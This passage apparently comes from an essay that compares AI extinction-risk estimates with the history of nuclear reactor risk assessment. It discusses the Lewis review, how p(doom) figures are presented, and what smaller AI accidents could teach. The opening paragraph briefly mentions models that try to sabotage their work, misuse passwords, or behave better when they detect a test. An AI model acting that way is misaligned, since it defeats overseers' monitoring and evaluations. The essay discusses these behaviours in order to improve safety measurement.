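AI developers could also collect failure data like the records kept for pumps and valves. For example, they can measure how often a monitor catches a model that tries to sabotage its work, or how often a model uses a password it shouldn't have. But unlike a pump, a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

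Anyone who publishes a p(doom) could publish a review of the estimate with it, as the regulator required the Lewis review to be sent out with the reactor study. Most people who read about reactor risk saw only the study's executive summary, just as most people who heard of Christiano's or Hubinger's estimates saw only a single percentage. Journalists may not print a separate list of caveats, but a forecaster can put the outcome, the period and the range of other informed estimates in the same sentence as the number.

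The recovery of nuclear risk assessment gives weaker support to estimates of extinction from AI. The field recovered because people could study an accident that confirmed part of its analysis, and because reactors then ran for decades and produced more data. Smaller AI accidents could provide similar evidence about some of Carlsmith's steps, such as how often people notice and contain a dangerous system, but much less about how often an uncontained failure would kill everyone.
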